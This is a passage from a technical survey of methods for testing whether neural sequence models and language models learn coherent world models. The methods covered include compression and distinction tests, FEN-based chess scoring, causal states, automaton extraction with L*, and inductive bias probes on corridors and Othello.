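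All of these probes read the network's last layer, which limits what they can show. A network might compute the board state in its middle layers and use it there to find the legal moves, so that the last layer makes no use of it even though the prediction depended on it earlier. Othello-GPT partly fits this account. The nonlinear probe's error rate on the synthetic model fell to 1.7% in the seventh layer and rose to 4.6% in the eighth and last. Li and colleagues also changed the predicted moves by editing the network's representation of the board, starting at an earlier layer and continuing through every later one.

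The chess results are therefore strong evidence that an accurate last-layer probe doesn't guarantee legal moves, and weaker evidence that the models don't use an internal representation of the board at all. Editing the middle layers of the same networks would directly test whether they use one. This test is possible because Balogh and Jelasity released all 48 models and 24 of the probes in *chess-models* on Hugging Face.

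## Testing language models through prompts

Many commercial language models return only text, so an experimenter cannot check whether each token clears an acceptance threshold. Vafa and colleagues adapted their two tests to such models by giving them some statements about a puzzle and asking whether one more statement would be valid.

### Three people and three seats

In the puzzle, A, B and C sit in a row of three seats. A statement gives either a person's seat ("A is in seat 1") or the distance between two people ("B is two seats away from C"). The six possible arrangements, written from left to right, are ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. The state is the set of arrangements that fit all the statements so far, and a new statement is valid if it fits at least one arrangement in that set.

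The statement "B is in seat 2" leaves ABC and CBA. The statement "A is two seats away from C" puts A and C at opposite ends, so it leaves the same two arrangements. A coherent model should therefore accept the same further statements after either one. This table shows a made-up model that doesn't:

| Further statement | Correct answer | Model's answer after "B is in seat 2" | Model's answer after "A is two seats away from C" |
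|---|---|---|---|
| C is in seat 3 | valid (fits ABC) | valid | valid |
| A is in seat 2 | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| A is in seat 3 | valid (fits CBA) | valid | invalid |

The last row is a compression error, and it is enough to fail the pair.

With only these two kinds of statement, the puzzle has 19 states, not counting contradictions. For any two of them, some statement is valid in one state and invalid in the other, so testing one statement at a time is enough to tell the true states apart. In cumulative Connect-4, by contrast, telling two states apart can take six moves.

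### From probabilities to verdicts

For each compression test, Vafa and colleagues draw up to two random statements, which determine a state. They then build two prefixes for that state from other random statements. They add only statements that allow all of the state's arrangements, and stop when no other arrangements remain.

The model receives one prefix and one further statement, reasons step by step, and gives its verdict after the word "Answer:". The experimenter asks about the same statement after the other prefix. This is done with five statements for each pair of prefixes, and the pair fails if the model accepts any of them after one prefix but not the other. The score is the share of 100 sampled states that pass, which is an upper bound, as in the taxi test. Decoding is greedy, so random sampling of tokens cannot explain a disagreement.

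For distinction recall, the experimenter draws five statements from the true boundary between two states and counts how many the model accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second. Vafa and colleagues did not compute distinction precision, which requires finding the model's own boundary by testing every statement, and every series of statements, that it might accept after one prefix and reject after the other. Each verdict needs a separate query with its own reasoning, and they judged that this would take too many queries. Testing only single statements would have taken about 30 queries per pair of prefixes, compared with 10 for recall, but there are 225 possible series of two statements, and longer series would add more.

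### The 2024 results

Vafa and colleagues tested eight models current in 2024. Task accuracy is the share of puzzles a model solved when the statements allowed only one arrangement.

| Model | Task accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
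| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it passed only 21% of the compression tests (compression precision) and separated different states with 56% of the boundary statements (distinction recall). Across the eight models, compression precision ranged from 8% to 53% and distinction recall from 18% to 57%.

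The paper's main text says that no model has a compression precision above 40%, and an appendix says that none exceeds 0.35, but the table gives Qwen 1.5 (110B) a score of 0.53. Both statements are true of the other seven models.

For comparison, a model that accepts every statement would score 1 on compression and 0 on recall. A model that flips a coin for each verdict would pass about 3% of compression tests and have a recall of 0.25, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 (8B) did no better than chance on recall.

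For a model between these extremes, suppose that each verdict is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The model gives the same verdict after both prefixes if it is right both times or wrong both times, so it passes all five comparisons with probability

$$\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)^5.$$

GPT-4's compression score of 0.21 corresponds to $p \approx 0.84$. Its recall of 0.56 should equal $p^2$, which gives $p \approx 0.75$. A model that judges about four in five statements correctly would produce roughly these scores. That error rate is high for such a small puzzle, but lower than a compression score of 0.21 suggests.

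In an earlier version of the paper, Vafa and colleagues also tested five of the models on puzzles with five people and five seats. GPT-4 solved 87% of the fully specified puzzles and scored 0.20 on compression and 0.38 on recall. The standard error of 0.126 on its compression score implies that they tested only about ten states.

### Scoring a predicted chess position

Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave GPT-4o the moves of a chess game and asked for the resulting position in FEN, a standard notation that gives the location of every piece, the side to move, the castling rights and some counters. They then compared the legal continuations from the predicted position with those from the true one.

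Counting wrong characters or squares would be simpler, but it would treat all errors alike. A predicted board whose only error is a missing king has 63 of its 64 squares right, yet no chess game can continue from it. An incorrect move number makes the string wrong without changing which moves are legal. Walker and Lyons point out that FEN also omits one part of the state, the earlier positions needed to tell whether a repetition has made the game a draw.

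Let $S$ be the true position and $\tilde S$ the predicted one. A program generates a continuation of $m$ moves by choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each step. The two scores are

$$\begin{aligned} p_m &= \Pr(\text{a continuation generated from } \tilde S \text{ is legal from } S),\\ r_m &= \Pr(\text{a continuation generated from } S \text{ is legal from } \tilde S).\end{aligned}$$

The first is a kind of precision and the second is a kind of recall. In the three-room corridor, suppose the walker is in room 1 and the model predicts room 2. With $m = 1$, the program chooses L or R from room 2. Precision is 1/2 because only R is legal from room 1. Recall is 1 because R, the only legal move from room 1, is also legal from room 2. With $m = 2$, recall is also 1/2, because RR is legal from room 1 but not from room 2.

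Long continuations reveal more differences but are hard to score. If each move has the same chance $p$ of being legal from the other position, a continuation of $m$ moves is legal with probability $p_m = p^m$, and finding one legal continuation takes about $1/p^m$ samples. Harang and colleagues instead estimate the share of still-legal continuations that remain legal after each additional move and multiply these shares. Under the same assumption, the number of samples needed then grows with the square of $m$ instead of exponentially.

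Harang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 10,000 Lichess games, in groups cut to lengths from 5 to 50 moves, and used four-move continuations. Average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to about 0.015 for the longest. If all four moves were equally likely to be legal, each would have about an 88% chance of being legal in the shortest games and a 35% chance in the longest. They write that the chance of a legal next move stays near one, which fits the short games much better than the long ones. GPT-4o still did far better than chance on short games, as random boards after five moves score about 0.0008.

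Across all games, precision tended to be higher when the FEN string needed fewer character edits to correct (a Kendall rank correlation of −0.69 between precision and the number of edits). The correlation weakened as games got longer, so counting edits is a poor substitute for measuring precision where the model makes many errors.

This method needs only one answer from the model per game, and a chess program does the remaining work. But the method tests whether the model can write out the position, while the seating test checks whether the model's verdicts depend only on the state. Harang and colleagues note that a badly formatted answer doesn't prove that the model has lost track of the game.

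*Beyond State Consistency* (2026) applies a related idea to models that predict the next state of a text-based environment. It treats a predicted state as equivalent to the real one if an AI agent would choose its actions with the same probabilities in both. This criterion doesn't require a complete list of legal moves, but it misses any error that doesn't change that agent's action probabilities.

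### Tests of newer models

No published study appears to have rerun the seating test on models from 2025 or 2026. Several later studies test related abilities, but none checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two prefixes that lead to the same state.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) has the puzzle closest to the seating test, though it used models from 2024. Three people stand in a line and swap places up to ten times, and the model has to say whether one person is to the left or right of another. GPT-4o was right at least 96% of the time for every number of swaps. Llama 3 (70B) fell to 54%, close to chance, after two swaps, but step-by-step reasoning kept its accuracy between 72% and 90%. The puzzle always has a single known arrangement, whereas the seating test requires a model to keep track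 of several possible arrangements.

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested newer models on chess questions. GPT-5 with reasoning enabled scored 97% on its basic rules category, which includes listing all legal moves and giving the exact position after up to 15 moves from a known position. A model that always gives the right position treats different move sequences leading to that position alike, at least when it writes down the board. These questions are easier than reconstructing a 50-move game, but the score suggests that GPT-4o's results are a poor guide to later models.

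By late 2026, researchers were also asking language models to write world models as programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (November 2026) reports that 134 of 135 programs for games passed its validity checks, but only 28 matched the reference structure exactly. The most common error was extra structure, but a program can have redundant states and still allow exactly the right moves. A structural mismatch is therefore weaker evidence of incoherence than a failed compression test.

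*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probability judgements are coherent, meaning that its overall probability for an event equals the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by the probability it gives each circumstance. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Persistent incoherence was unrelated to the length of the models' reasoning, so longer reasoning may not be enough to remove it.

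### Errors that come from the prompt

The result of a prompt-based test depends on the question, the examples and the answer format as well as the model. Harang and colleagues consider sensitivity to the prompt a major limitation of their method. In *From Word to World* (2025), adding three examples to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 57% to 73% in predicting the next state of a simulated science environment.

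Answer formats can cause errors that have nothing to do with the state. If a model numbers the seats from 0, its seat 1 is the middle one. The grading method in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore first determines whether a model's reasoning counts from 0 or from 1. Wen and colleagues reduced such errors by requiring a fixed final line and showing an example of it. When they changed the examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score fell only from 24.1% to 23.4%. When they added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt, it rose to 31.0%. The list contains no new information, so some of the original errors came from misreading the FEN string.

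The wording of the prefixes is harder to control, because the compression test has to vary it. "B is in seat 2" states directly what a model has to infer from "A is two seats away from C", and the second statement is also ambiguous unless the prompt makes clear that the seats are in a row. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o's mistakes stayed consistent when they rephrased or translated a prompt, but often not when they used a substantially different prompt that relied on the same information. Phrasing alone is therefore less likely to explain the low compression scores. An experimenter could check by rewording the statements and measuring how often the model's verdicts change.

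A model may also misinterpret "valid". In the seating test, a statement is valid if it *could* be true, but a model might accept only statements that *must* be true. After "B is in seat 2", such a model would reject both "A is in seat 1" and "A is in seat 3", since neither is certain. This lowers its distinction recall. It would still solve every fully specified puzzle, because when only one arrangement remains, any statement that could be true must be true. GPT-4's perfect task accuracy therefore doesn't show that it interpreted "valid" correctly in the other tests.

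A consistent misreading cannot explain the compression scores, though. Two prefixes that leave the same arrangements possible also make the same statements certain, so a model that always treated "valid" as "must be true" would still score 1. It would score lower only if it switched between the two readings or made other mistakes.

Clearer instructions may not fully solve this problem, because models can confuse possibility with necessity even when the task is explicit. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to reconstruct the moves that led to given chess positions. In one case, it found a legal game of 47 moves, counting each side's moves separately, and concluded that the requested 45-move game was impossible because a pawn would block a bishop's path, but the bishop can pass before the pawn arrives. GPT-6 Astra gave the correct final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without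 tools and 6 of 24 with code. Pricope chose most of the 12 tasks partly because the model had failed them, so these figures show that the confusion still occurs but not how common it is.

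## Testing when the rules are probabilistic, unbounded or unknown

The compression and distinction tests compare the suffixes that a model accepts with those that a known finite automaton allows. They miss differences in probability between legal tokens, and they don't directly apply if the world has infinitely many states or if nobody knows its rules.

### Histories that predict the same future

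Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Every sequence of heads (H) and tails (T) is possible, so the DFA for this world has a single state. A model that gives each side 50% after every history therefore passes every compression test, and a distinction test has no pair of states to compare. Yet the model has learned nothing about the coins. After one H, the 90% coin is probably in use, and the chance of another H is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After one T, the chance of an H is only 0.18.

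Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, defines states in a way that captures this difference. Two histories $s$ and $t$ are equivalent if they give the same distribution over futures:

$$s \sim t \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad P(x \mid s) = P(x \mid t) \ \text{ for every suffix } x.$$

This is the Myhill-Nerode relation with equal probability in place of equal validity. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) call the resulting classes causal states and show that they give the smallest description that still predicts the process accurately. In *Generative Sequence Modeling for Infinite Memory Processes via Predictive States*, Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) prefer the name "predictive states", because the definition concerns prediction, not causation.

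For the coins, only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. If this difference is $d$, the chance that the next toss is heads is

$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 9^d + 0.1}{9^d + 1}.$$

The histories H and HHT both have $d = 1$, so they are in the same causal state, while H and T are in different ones. Every value of $d$ gives a different probability, so this world has infinitely many causal states, even though it has only two coins and its DFA has one state. Results about accepting and rejecting sequences therefore need not carry over to probabilities. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) proves that the deterministic and nondeterministic versions of one class of automata accept the same languages but can't express the same probability distributions.

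### A distance in place of the threshold

An experimenter can keep the probabilities by measuring how far apart a model's predictions are after two histories. One standard measure is the total variation distance over suffixes of length $k$:

$$d_k(s,t) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{|x| = k} \left| m(x \mid s) - m(x \mid t) \right|.$$

$m(x \mid s)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole suffix $x$ after $s$. With the correct probabilities, the distance between H and T is 0.64 for one toss and approaches 0.8 for long futures, while the distance between H and HHT is 0 at every length. Suppose instead that a model predicts each toss from the last toss alone, giving heads a probability of 82% after H and 18% after T. This model accepts both sides after every history, so it passes the original compression test, but its distance between H and HHT is 0.64.

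A distance also removes the cliff at the acceptance threshold, where a tiny difference in probability can fail a pair.

The choice of distance still matters. After HH the chance of heads is 0.890, and after HHHHH it is 0.900. If two tails follow, the chances become 0.50 and 0.899 respectively. *Characterizing Agent-Based Model Dynamics via ε-Machines and Kolmogorov-Style Complexity* (2025) groups histories into states by comparing only next-token distributions, which could miss this difference. Total variation over the whole future is also small, about 0.012, because two tails in a row are unlikely after either history.

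In *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019) instead compare the probability of each suffix's last token, given everything before it, and take the largest difference. On this measure, HH and HHHHH differ by at least 0.40. Using conditional probabilities also avoids comparing the total probabilities of long suffixes, which are close to zero after any history.

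Weiss and colleagues treat two histories as equal if none of the model's token probabilities after them differ by more than a tolerance $t$. Two histories can then each equal a third without equaling each other. With $t = 0.05$, a probability of 0.50 equals 0.55, and 0.55 equals 0.60, but 0.50 does not equal 0.60. This is a problem when sorting histories into states, but not when comparing two chosen histories. Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023), in *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models*, avoid it by dividing the possible distributions into fixed bins, but nearly equal distributions can then fall into different bins. A tolerance can also hide illegal tokens, because at $t = 0.05$ a probability of 0.04 counts as equal to zero.

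Laufer and Kleinberg (2025), in *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models*, keep a DFA as the statement of the rules but measure compliance with probabilities. A model $(\epsilon, \delta)$-matches the DFA if it meets two conditions. Its behaviour after any two prefixes that lead to the same state differs by at most $\epsilon$. After prefixes that lead to different states, the probability it gives to suffixes that the DFA treats differently diverges by at least $\delta$. They call the measure behind this definition Myhill-Nerode Divergence. (Their $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, not an acceptance threshold.)

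The last-token model of the corridor had a distinction recall of 0 for the suffix R, which is legal in room 1 but not in room 3. A graded measure can show that the model partly separates these rooms, because it gives R a probability of 1 after RL and only 0.4 after RR. The model also gives L a probability of 0.6 after one route to room 2 and 0 after another. If $\epsilon$ limits the simple difference in probability, it must be at least 0.6 for the model to match the corridor.

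However, a difference in probability is not always an error. The longer a random-walk taxi route has lasted, the more likely it is to end soon, so a perfect predictor of those data would match the street map only with a large $\epsilon$. Before using a distance, the experimenter has to decide whether the model should reproduce the data's probabilities or only the rules.

Causal states can also be coarser than the real state of the world. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) notes that a model that already predicts almost optimally, however large, need not represent distinctions that don't affect its predictions. The paper proposes allowing more external inputs, such as changes of camera viewpoint, so that more differences between histories affect some possible future.

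### Full recovery and valid generation

Some worlds have infinitely many states even without probabilities. One is the language in Rabin and Scott's example, where each sequence has some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s. We can still test whether a model accepts the same suffixes after two prefixes, but any fixed limit on suffix length will be too short for some pairs. For example, the shortest suffix that separates a prefix of ten 0s from a prefix of twenty has eleven tokens.

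Soundness is easier to test in such a world. Balogh and Jelasity define it using only the set of legal next tokens after each valid prefix. The tester therefore needs a program that computes this set, but not a finite automaton. For the matching 0s, the program can be a simple counter.

There is also a theoretical reason to test soundness separately from full recovery, given in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). The paper builds on Gold's 1967 model of learning. An adversary picks one language from a known list and reveals its valid sequences one at a time, eventually including all of them and never showing invalid ones. After each example the learner guesses the language, and it succeeds if its guesses are correct from some point on. Gold proved that no learner can always succeed, even if every language on the list can be described by a DFA.

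Kleinberg and Mullainathan review a proof that uses sets of integers, but the same argument works with corridors. Corridor $n$ has $n$ rooms on each side of the starting room, for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. One additional world has no walls, so every sequence of L and R is valid there. A DFA can describe each of these worlds.

The adversary starts by listing walks from corridor 1. The learner must eventually guess corridor 1, or it would fail if that were the true world. When it does, the adversary moves on to corridor 2 and waits for that guess, then to corridor 3, and so on. At each corridor $n$, the adversary first lists every walk of up to $n$ steps, all of which fit inside the corridor. The complete list therefore contains every possible walk, so it is a proper list for the world with no walls. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on that world.

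Generation requires less, since the learner only has to produce new valid sequences from some point on. In this example, it can find the smallest corridor that contains all the walks so far and generate a new walk inside it. The true world is at least that large, so the walk is valid. If there are no walls, the learner makes only legal moves even though it never identifies the world.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm can do this for every countable list of languages. The general case is harder because there may be no smallest candidate. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why an obvious method, using the first language on the list that contains all the examples, can fail. If that language contains the true one plus other strings, no valid example will ever rule it out. Their algorithm keeps refining its candidates, which can become ever sparser subsets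 of the true language, so it gains validity but loses breadth. They also extend the result to prompts chosen by the adversary, which is closer to a soundness test, where a model has to continue any valid prefix.

These results favour testing soundness, because a model trained on samples may be unable to recover the whole language, while illegal continuations are avoidable in principle. But Gold's theorem doesn't rule out a taxi model learning the Manhattan map from routes, provided the model can assume a limit on the map's size. There are only finitely many automata of any given size over a fixed set of tokens, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that a learner can identify the true language from any finite list of candidates. Both theorems also allow unlimited examples and computation, so little follows from them about what a particular network will learn.

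Soundness is also too weak on its own for many uses, as the sound corridor model that never reaches room 3 shows.

### Extracting the rules from a network

A soundness test still requires someone to know which moves are legal. If nobody does, an experimenter can extract an automaton that describes the network's behaviour and examine that. The standard method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses membership queries to test whether the network accepts a sequence, and equivalence queries to test whether a proposed automaton matches the network. If the automaton doesn't match, the equivalence query returns a counterexample, a sequence on which the two disagree.

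Suppose a network has learned the three-room corridor perfectly. L* first finds that the network accepts the empty walk and R but rejects L. It proposes an automaton with one accepting state, in which R changes nothing and L leads to a reject state. The walk RL is a counterexample, because the network accepts it and the automaton doesn't. L must therefore be legal after R but not at the start, so these are different states. The next proposal still treats R and RR as the same state, and the counterexample RRR separates them. The table now has four different rows, one for each state of the corridor's DFA:

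| Prefix | Prefix alone | Followed by L | Followed by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| L | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| R | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| RR | accepted | accepted | rejected |

L and R are separating suffixes in the Myhill-Nerode sense, but L* found them from the network's answers instead of from known rules.

Nobody can answer an equivalence query for a neural network exactly, since that would mean checking every sequence. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) approximated the answer for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and update a vector of numbers. They divide the possible vectors into regions and treat each region as a state of an automaton. When this automaton and the one L* proposes disagree on a sequence, they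 run the network on it. If the network also disagrees with L*'s automaton, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions are too coarse and need splitting.

In 36 of 54 experiments with small random languages, the method recovered exactly the language the network had been trained on. It also found errors in networks with perfect test scores. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that this network accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The test strings came from the same generator as the training strings, so a perfect score was poor evidence about how the network would classify other strings.

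The method never produced a usable automaton for the email network. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and classified the training strings little better than chance. The counterexamples were still genuine, because each one had been confirmed against the network itself.

### Extraction from transformers

Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) extended L* to transformer language models in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*. Their method requires only the model's token probabilities and a rule for which tokens count as accepted. The model generates sequences, and at every prefix the algorithm records which tokens the model accepts next and whether the sequence may end there. If the proposed automaton forbids a token that the model accepts, the algorithm has the model continue from that token to a complete sequence, which becomes a counterexample.

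They tested the method on small transformers trained on 11 languages whose automata have between 2 and 86 states. It recovered the correct automaton for most of the well-trained models. One exception was a model trained on parity, the language of binary strings with an odd number of 1s, for which the extracted automaton had 26 states instead of the two needed. L* adds a state only after finding a suffix that the model treats differently, so the model itself was distinguishing between equivalent prefixes, as in a compression error.

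All 1,000 strings this model generated were valid, so sampling alone revealed no errors. Bhattamishra and colleagues then listed 1,000 strings on which the extracted automaton disagreed with the true rule, and the model was wrong on 987 of them. Extracting the automaton took under 10 seconds, and finding the strings took 16.

They also prompted two general-purpose language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, to generate strings from five simple languages. The extracted automata predicted every acceptance decision correctly on 94% to 100% of newly generated strings. Most were much larger than the true automata:

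| Language | True states | Extracted from 1B model | Extracted from 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitions of 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| No three 0s in a row | 4 | 7 | 35 |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 61 | 128 |
| Odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 39 |
| Balanced brackets, at most four deep | 6 | 53 | 99 |

Although Bhattamishra and colleagues found the larger model more accurate overall, it produced the larger automaton in four of the five languages. The number of extra states is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model has learned the rules.

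Scale is the main obstacle. With two types of bracket instead of one, the algorithm found over 1,000 states but still no automaton consistent with its examples. It also needs more computation as the vocabulary grows, and ordinary text has a far larger vocabulary than the two or three symbols used here.

An extracted automaton describes the model's rules, which may differ from the world's. Comparing automata from two models can reveal errors without a full set of rules, because at least one model must be wrong wherever the models themselves disagree. A person then has to judge only those cases. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared their two language models this way. For bracket strings, the smaller model was wrong on all of the first 50 strings where the automata disagreed. For the language of alternating 0s and 1s, it was wrong on only about 60% of the first 50 such strings. The larger model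 was wrong on the rest, mostly because it rejected valid strings.

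## Testing what a model carries over to new tasks

All the tests so far examine a trained model as it stands. But developers train many models on a large set of sequences and then fine-tune them, which means training them further on a little data for a new task. A network with a coherent model of the Othello board should quickly learn to tell which player has more discs, since the answer depends only on the board. Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2025) turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to extrapolate in one way when the data allow several.

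### How the probe works

The experimenter creates a task by labelling each state 0 or 1 with a coin toss. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on a small set of prefixes, each paired with the label of the state it leads to, and record the labels the model predicts for other prefixes. Because the labels are arbitrary, a model can predict them well for other prefixes only if it treats prefixes that lead to the same state in the same way.

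Vafa, Chang and colleagues repeat this with 100 sets of 100 labelled prefixes, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the model each time. Write $\hat m_D(s)$ for the label that the model predicts after prefix $s$ once it has been through dataset $D$. The agreement between two prefixes is the share of datasets on which their predictions match:

$$A(s,t) = \Pr_D\left[\hat m_D(s) = \hat m_D(t)\right].$$

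Let $A_{\text{same}}$ be the average agreement over pairs that lead to the same state, and $A_{\text{diff}}$ the average over pairs that lead to different states. A model that relies on the state has $A_{\text{same}} = 1$. Its $A_{\text{diff}}$ is 1/2, because two different states get the same label half the time by chance. The published scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one, and a simple rescaling with those endpoints is

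$$\text{R-IB} = 2A_{\text{same}} - 1, \qquad \text{D-IB} = 2(1 - A_{\text{diff}}).$$

R-IB measures how well the model respects state, and D-IB measures how well it distinguishes states. They correspond to the compression and distinction tests, and a model can just as easily score well on only one of them. A model that predicts 1 for every prefix has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0. A model that guesses separately for every prefix has an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

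Two networks with identical token probabilities always get identical compression and distinction scores. Their probe results can still differ, because the networks may compute those probabilities in different ways and so learn a new task differently.

Here are the predictions of a made-up model of the three-room corridor, fine-tuned on four datasets:

| Prefix | Room | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
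|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RLR | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RRL | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RR | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model makes one mistake, in dataset 3, where the true label of room 2 is 0 but the model predicts 1 after RRL, perhaps because RRL ends in L, as RL does. The two prefixes for room 2 agree on three datasets out of four, so R-IB is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. The five pairs of prefixes that lead to different rooms agree in 12 of 20 comparisons, so D-IB is 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. Without the mistake, both scores would be 1.

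### Results for corridors and Othello

Vafa, Chang and colleagues used corridors of two to five positions, with a third token for staying put, and trained models on 10 million tokens of random walks. For Othello, they trained models on 20 million games. They compared a transformer with four recurrent architectures, the older RNN and LSTM and the newer Mamba and Mamba-2. After pretraining, every model's top prediction was legal 100% of the time in the five-position corridor and at least 99.2% in Othello.

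The baseline is a network of the same architecture that starts fine-tuning from random weights. Each table cell gives the baseline's score first, then the pretrained model's. The corridor has five positions. The standard errors are at most 0.034.

| Architecture | Corridor R-IB | Corridor D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
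| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Scores were high in the shortest corridors and fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer consistently scored lowest. Its R-IB of 0.48 in the five-position corridor is poor, given that it had already learned to predict walls perfectly and that 100 labelled prefixes include about 20 for each position on average.

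In Othello, pretraining lowered D-IB for all five architectures and raised R-IB for all except the transformer, whose R-IB barely changed. On these two measures, a transformer pretrained on 20 million games is no better a starting point than one with random weights.

In random Othello games, two prefixes that reach the same board almost always contain the same moves in a different order, so a model could score well just by checking which moves occurred. Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore used every prefix of 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves and end on the same board. The low D-IB is more surprising in one respect with these prefixes, because most pairs differ in length and a model could tell them apart by counting moves.

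D-IB is also a harsh standard for Othello because the labels are coin flips, so a learner can't work out the correct label for a board missing from the training set. Giving that board the label of the most similar one would be reasonable, but D-IB counts this as a failure to distinguish the two. R-IB doesn't have this problem. Any model whose predictions depended only on the board would have an R-IB of 1. All five models scored below 1, so the order of the moves must have affected their predictions.

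The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 labelled prefixes, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36, because it gave most prefixes the same label. With 500, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85, because it often gave different labels even to equivalent prefixes.

### Merging states that allow the same moves

A network trained to predict legal moves may not learn to separate two states that allow the same moves. To test whether this explains the low scores, Vafa, Chang and colleagues split D-IB into two parts. One part covers pairs of different states with the same legal next tokens, such as positions 2 and 3 in the five-position corridor. The other covers pairs whose legal next tokens differ, such as positions 1 and 2. If models merge states with the same legal moves, D-IB should be lower for the first kind of pair.

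D-IB was lower for all five architectures in both the corridor and Othello. For the transformer, it was 0.63 against 0.71 in the corridor and 0.46 against 0.63 in Othello. In a further experiment, Othello models fine-tuned to output the whole board often predicted a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

The corridor result could also be explained by the distance between positions. The three middle positions, which share their legal moves, are on average 1.3 steps apart, while pairs with different legal moves are on average 2.3 steps apart. A model that is sometimes off by one step would confuse neighbours most often, so it would show the same gap even if legal moves had no effect on its errors. Similarly, Othello boards that allow the same moves probably have more discs in common than other pairs of boards. The board-prediction experiment is some evidence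 against this simpler explanation, since a random error in the board would often change the legal moves.

This kind of merging would not prove that a model lacks the finer distinctions. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model stores intersections with the same legal moves close together, but its map still separates them.

### New questions about the Othello board

The probe's labels are artificial, so Vafa, Chang and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello models on three real questions about the board: whether there are more black or white discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edge. They summarised the probe scores as the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which should be high for a good model. In this table the network with random weights again comes first:

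| Architecture | Ratio | Disc majority | Top or bottom | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 22.8 → 3.1 | 75.5% → 79.2% | 80.6% → 85.6% | 81.6% → 96.4% |
| LSTM | 1.4 → 1.4 | 78.6% → 90.1% | 86.4% → 92.7% | 95.3% → 98.2% |
| Transformer | 4.5 → 1.9 | 75.4% → 95.6% | 85.5% → 96.5% | 96.7% → 99.6% |
| Mamba | 4.3 → 2.5 | 81.6% → 93.7% | 88.8% → 93.1% | 95.2% → 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 4.5 → 2.1 | 82.1% → 97.0% | 89.1% → 97.6% | 96.9% → 99.5% |

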